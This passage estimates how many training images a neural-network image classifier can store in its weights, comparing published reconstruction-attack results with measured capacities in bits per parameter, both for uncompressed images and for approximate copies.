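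The figure of 597 assumes that each image takes its full 24,576 bits. Good statistical models can compress CIFAR-10 images to about 3 bits per pixel value, and at that rate the same 14.7 million bits would hold about 1,600 images. Using such a compact code requires knowledge of what photographs look like, which must be stored in the weights or supplied by the attacker.

Approximate copies take even less space. Cheng uses a standard result from information theory, that describing a Gaussian value with variance σ² to within an average squared error D takes ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. If the error is a quarter of the variance, this is 1 bit per value, or 3,072 bits per image, and the classifier could hold about 4,800 images. By the same formula, an SSIM of 0.4 could take as little as 0.2 bits per value if the brightness was right, which would allow about 23,000 images. Real pixels aren't independent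 Gaussian values, but the calculation shows that the number of images a network can hold depends strongly on the quality required.

The figure for random text may also be wrong for this classifier. At the lowest and highest capacities measured in other networks, 0.785 and 3.95 bits per parameter, the classifier would have room for 130 and 655 uncompressed images, respectively.

Finally, the 40 good reconstructions that Buzaglo and colleagues obtained from the two-class network are only a lower bound on the number of images it stores, and they may contain much less than 24,576 bits each. The following table converts the results of several attacks into bits per parameter, first for uncompressed images and then for approximate copies at 1 bit per pixel value:

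| Network and training set | Parameters | Images recovered | Bits per parameter, uncompressed | Bits per parameter, approximate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier with 10 neurons per layer, n = 10 | 30,840 | 10 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Classifier with 1,000 neurons per layer, n = 500 | 4,074,000 | 40 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random features model, n = 100 | 3,072,000 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Classifier with 4,096 neurons per layer, starting weights known, n = 500 | 29.4 million | 472 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

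The smallest classifier would need 8 bits per parameter to store its ten images uncompressed, about twice the highest capacity measured in the previous comparison. It probably stores rough versions instead, which would take about 1 bit per parameter or less. Similarly, if Gu and colleagues' generator with a separate label for each image could return about 32,500 different CIFAR-10 images, its roughly 56 million parameters would have to store 14 bits each for uncompressed images, but only 1.8 for approximate ones.

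The images recovered from the wide classifiers would fill at most about half of the lowest measured capacity if they were uncompressed, and less than a tenth if they were approximate copies. The training set of 500 images takes up 12.3 million bits uncompressed, so exact copies of all of them would fit into the 14.7 million bits that the figure for random text allows. A training set of 100 images would fill only a sixth of that space, yet at that size the share of images recovered from a classifier with this layout had already fallen to 40 percent. The network that Buzaglo and colleagues trained on 5,000 images could hold its training set almost four times over at the same number of bits per parameter. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to explain the decline in recovery in these networks, unless image classifiers can store much less per parameter than language models.

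A classifier with enough space to store its training images may not use it for that. It only has to get the labels right, whereas a language model trained on random strings can lower its training loss only by storing them. The labels of 500 animals and vehicles contain at most 500 bits, so Morris and colleagues' method, applied to this classifier's outputs, could measure at most 500 memorised bits. Forty approximate images at 1 bit per pixel value contain about 123,000 bits. Most of what the attack recovered must therefore have entered the weights as a by-product of fitting the labels, because each training step adds multiples of the images to the first layer. Neither the label-capacity theorems nor measurements on random labels limit that by-product, and nobody has measured how its total size changes as the training set grows.
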